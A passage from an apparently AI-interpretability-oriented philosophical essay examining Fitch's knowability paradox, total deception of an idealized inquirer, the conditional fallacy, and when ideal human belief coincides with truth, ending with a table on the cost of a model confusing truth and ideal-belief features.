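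Timothy Williamson tried to revive the paradox within Tennant's limits. Suppose a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever finds out. Williamson considers the statement "There is a fragment there, and if anyone ever knows this, the number of books now on my desk is even." Logicians count an if-statement as true whenever the if-part is false, so the whole statement is true. If somebody could know it, she would know about the fragment, and the number would then have to be even. But a particular number can't be even in one possible situation and odd in another, so the number is actually even. The same reasoning with "odd" proves that it is odd. Tennant answers that if there are 13 books on the desk, knowing the first statement would require 13 to be even, which is a contradiction, so the statement isn't Cartesian.

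Dummett restricted the principle to basic statements and determined the truth of compound ones from their parts. "P, and nobody ever knows p" is compound, so it can be true even though nobody could know it. But the restriction also leaves out many compound statements that people can obviously know. It is also unclear whether "Somebody knows p" is basic. If it is, the paradox can return. Suppose that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Then if p is knowable, "Somebody knows p" is knowable too. Under Dummett's principle, a basic statement is true if and only if it is knowable, so somebody does know p.

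Dummett also rejected part of the logic behind the proof. In intuitionistic logic, which he favored, showing that a statement can't be false is not enough to show that it is true. Fitch's argument then shows that there are no unknown truths, but not that people know every truth. This position still has a problem, because in this logic the knowability principle implies that a statement is false if nobody ever knows that it is true. Suppose nobody ever learns whether the number of Caesar's hairs was even. Then nobody ever knows that it was even, so it wasn't even. Nobody ever knows that it wasn't even either, so it isn't the case that it wasn't even. These conclusions contradict each other, so Dummett can't say of any question that nobody ever learns the answer. He can say only that people don't settle every question, which in his logic is a weaker claim.

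Dorothy Edgington's solution separates the situation in which somebody knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows, an onlooker at a card game sees that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. The onlooker can know this, though no player could. Edgington therefore requires only that if p is true in our actual situation, somebody in some possible situation could know that p is true in ours. That person could also know that nobody in our situation ever finds out.

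This suits an idealized human well, because he too is a merely possible person whom we imagine judging our world. But Williamson objects that if p is true in our actual situation, then "p is true in that situation" holds necessarily, so Edgington's principle doesn't cover facts that might have been otherwise. He also asks how someone in a merely possible situation could think about ours, since the two aren't causally connected and that person would use the word "actual" to mean their own situation. Edgington has since answered that the possible knower can share the relevant part of our history, up to the point where the situations diverge.

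Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof is flawed at all. None of these solutions shows that anybody could now find out about Caesar's hairs. They defend a limited form of coverage against a logical objection, but leave open how much evidence the idealized human has.

### Ideal beliefs that are false

The idealized human could still be wrong if somebody could deceive them completely. The guard at the monitor is wrong about the diamond, but his conditions are far from ideal. Putnam's "good enough" conditions for judging "The diamond is in the vault" would include opening the vault.

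Suppose instead that the thief swaps the diamond for a stone that matches it atom for atom. He destroys the original and every trace of the theft, and dies without telling anyone. The idealized human would believe "This is the stone the museum bought", and no test would ever change his mind, but a realist would say he is wrong.

Someone who defines truth as ideal belief can respond in two ways. She can accept that the belief is true, which implies that the theft didn't happen even though the thief carried it out. Or she can add what a witness to the swap would have seen to the idealized human's evidence, as with Caesar's hairs. His belief is then correct, but it rests on evidence that nobody can obtain, so the labelers could no longer approach his beliefs by working harder.

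Putnam argued in 1981 that some kinds of total deception are impossible. A brain that had spent its whole life in a vat, connected to a computer, could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" would have no connection to real vats. Whatever its merits, this argument doesn't rule out deception about a single stolen diamond, since people who talk about diamonds have handled many real ones.

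The same problem arises on a larger scale when rival theories fit all possible evidence, because an idealized human who believed the wrong one would never find evidence against it.

### When the inquirer changes the facts

Even without deception, asking what an ideal inquirer would believe can give the wrong answer, because his presence may change the fact in question. "No ideal inquirer exists" is presumably true, but an ideal inquirer would know that he existed and reject it, so coverage fails. Correctness fails too, because he would believe "An ideal inquirer exists", which is presumably false.

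In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It arises when we define something by what would happen under some condition, and the condition can itself affect the thing we are defining. *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2005) gives an example from the theory of knowledge. On one theory, a person knows something only if there is no truth that would destroy her justification for it if she were justified in believing that truth. Suppose it is raining, and Ann knows that she doesn't believe it is. If she were justified in believing that it was raining, she would no longer be justified in thinking that she lacked that belief. The theory therefore implies, absurdly, that Ann can't know that she lacks it.

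In 1982, Alvin Plantinga argued that Peircean definitions of truth commit the fallacy. Let Q be "Conditions for inquiry are ideal", and suppose that a statement is true if and only if people would believe it if Q were true.

1. The definition applies to Q itself, so Q is true if and only if people would believe Q if Q were true.
2. Suppose Q is true. Then, by step 1, people would believe Q if Q were true. Since Q is true, they do believe it.
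3. So if Q is true, people believe Q. This follows from a definition that is supposed to hold necessarily, so it holds in every possible situation. In particular, if Q were true, people would believe Q.
4. By step 1, Q is true.

If the definition is right, conditions for inquiry are therefore already ideal. Plantinga added an assumption about necessity and concluded that they must be ideal in every possible situation. Since no human inquirer exists necessarily, he argued that the only sensible way to hold this view of truth is to believe in God.

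Brogaard and Salerno point out that the argument depends on one set of ideal conditions for every statement. If each statement has its own ideal conditions, as Putnam proposes, the conditions for judging a statement about a chair differ from the conditions for judging whether those conditions hold, so step 1 doesn't follow. But they found a statement for which the fallacy still arises: "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true." Any conditions that are ideal for judging this statement make it true. A version of Plantinga's argument then shows that it is true in every possible situation, so there could never have been a universe without anyone to judge anything. This conclusion no longer requires God, but it is still hard to believe of the universe before life began.

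Ordinary checks can have the same defect. If an inspector enters the vault to check "Nobody is in the vault", she makes it false. The remedy is to specify which situation the question is about, for example by asking whether anybody was there just before she went in. Edgington's remedy does the same for the idealized human. We ask what he would believe about our world as it is without him, so he can correctly believe that it contains no ideal inquirer. The definition of a belief feature should likewise have the person judge the situation in the text from outside it.

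### When it matters

Whether the idealized human's beliefs match the truth depends on the kind of question. In the table at the end, he has unlimited time, makes no careless errors and has all the evidence that people have or could still gather.

Some mathematical questions remain open even for him. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no collection is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. He could adopt a new axiom that settled it, but another idealized human might adopt one that gave the opposite answer. He may be able to settle other questions only if the answer is no. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, he will eventually find an exception by checking each even number in turn. If it is true but has no proof, he can go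 on checking forever, becoming more confident without ever being certain.

Humor may be different because human judgment arguably settles what is funny. Misak attributes to Wright and others the view that truth is correspondence to reality for ordinary objects, but superassertibility in ethics and comedy. On this view, a joke is funny if the judgment that it is funny would survive any further reflection and information, so ideal belief about what is funny can't be wrong. Misak prefers one account of truth for all subjects, with different ways of finding it out. She argues that once correspondence is one kind of truth among several, critics will always say that superassertibility is merely the best we can do where there is no real truth. On either account, we would have to specify whose sense of humor counts.

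A model's features for truth and ideal belief may match even where truth and ideal belief differ, as with Caesar's hairs, or with the perfect theft if it left no trace that the model could have learned from. Mistaking one feature for the other does harm when the model has relevant information that the human lacks.

| Kind of question | Do ideal human belief and truth coincide? | Cost of mistaking one for the other |
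|---|---|---|
| Decidable mathematics (a distant digit of π) | Yes | None, though a person with limited time could be wrong |
| Undecidable mathematics (the continuum hypothesis) | No, if it has an answer that nobody can prove. If truth requires proof, there is no truth for him to miss | Probably none, since the model has no proof either |
| Repeatable observations (how strongly a coin favors heads) | Yes, more and more closely as he gathers evidence, unless he ruled out the truth beforehand | Little |
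| Lost past facts (Caesar's hairs) | No, if there is still a truth about them | None, if the model has only the surviving evidence |
| Concealed present facts (a diamond that a thief has secretly taken) | Yes if some check would reveal the theft, no if every check would mislead him | Possibly very high, since the model may know about the theft |
| Matters that human judgment arguably settles (whether a joke is funny) | Yes, if ideal judgment is what makes the joke funny | None, provided that the feature represents the right people |
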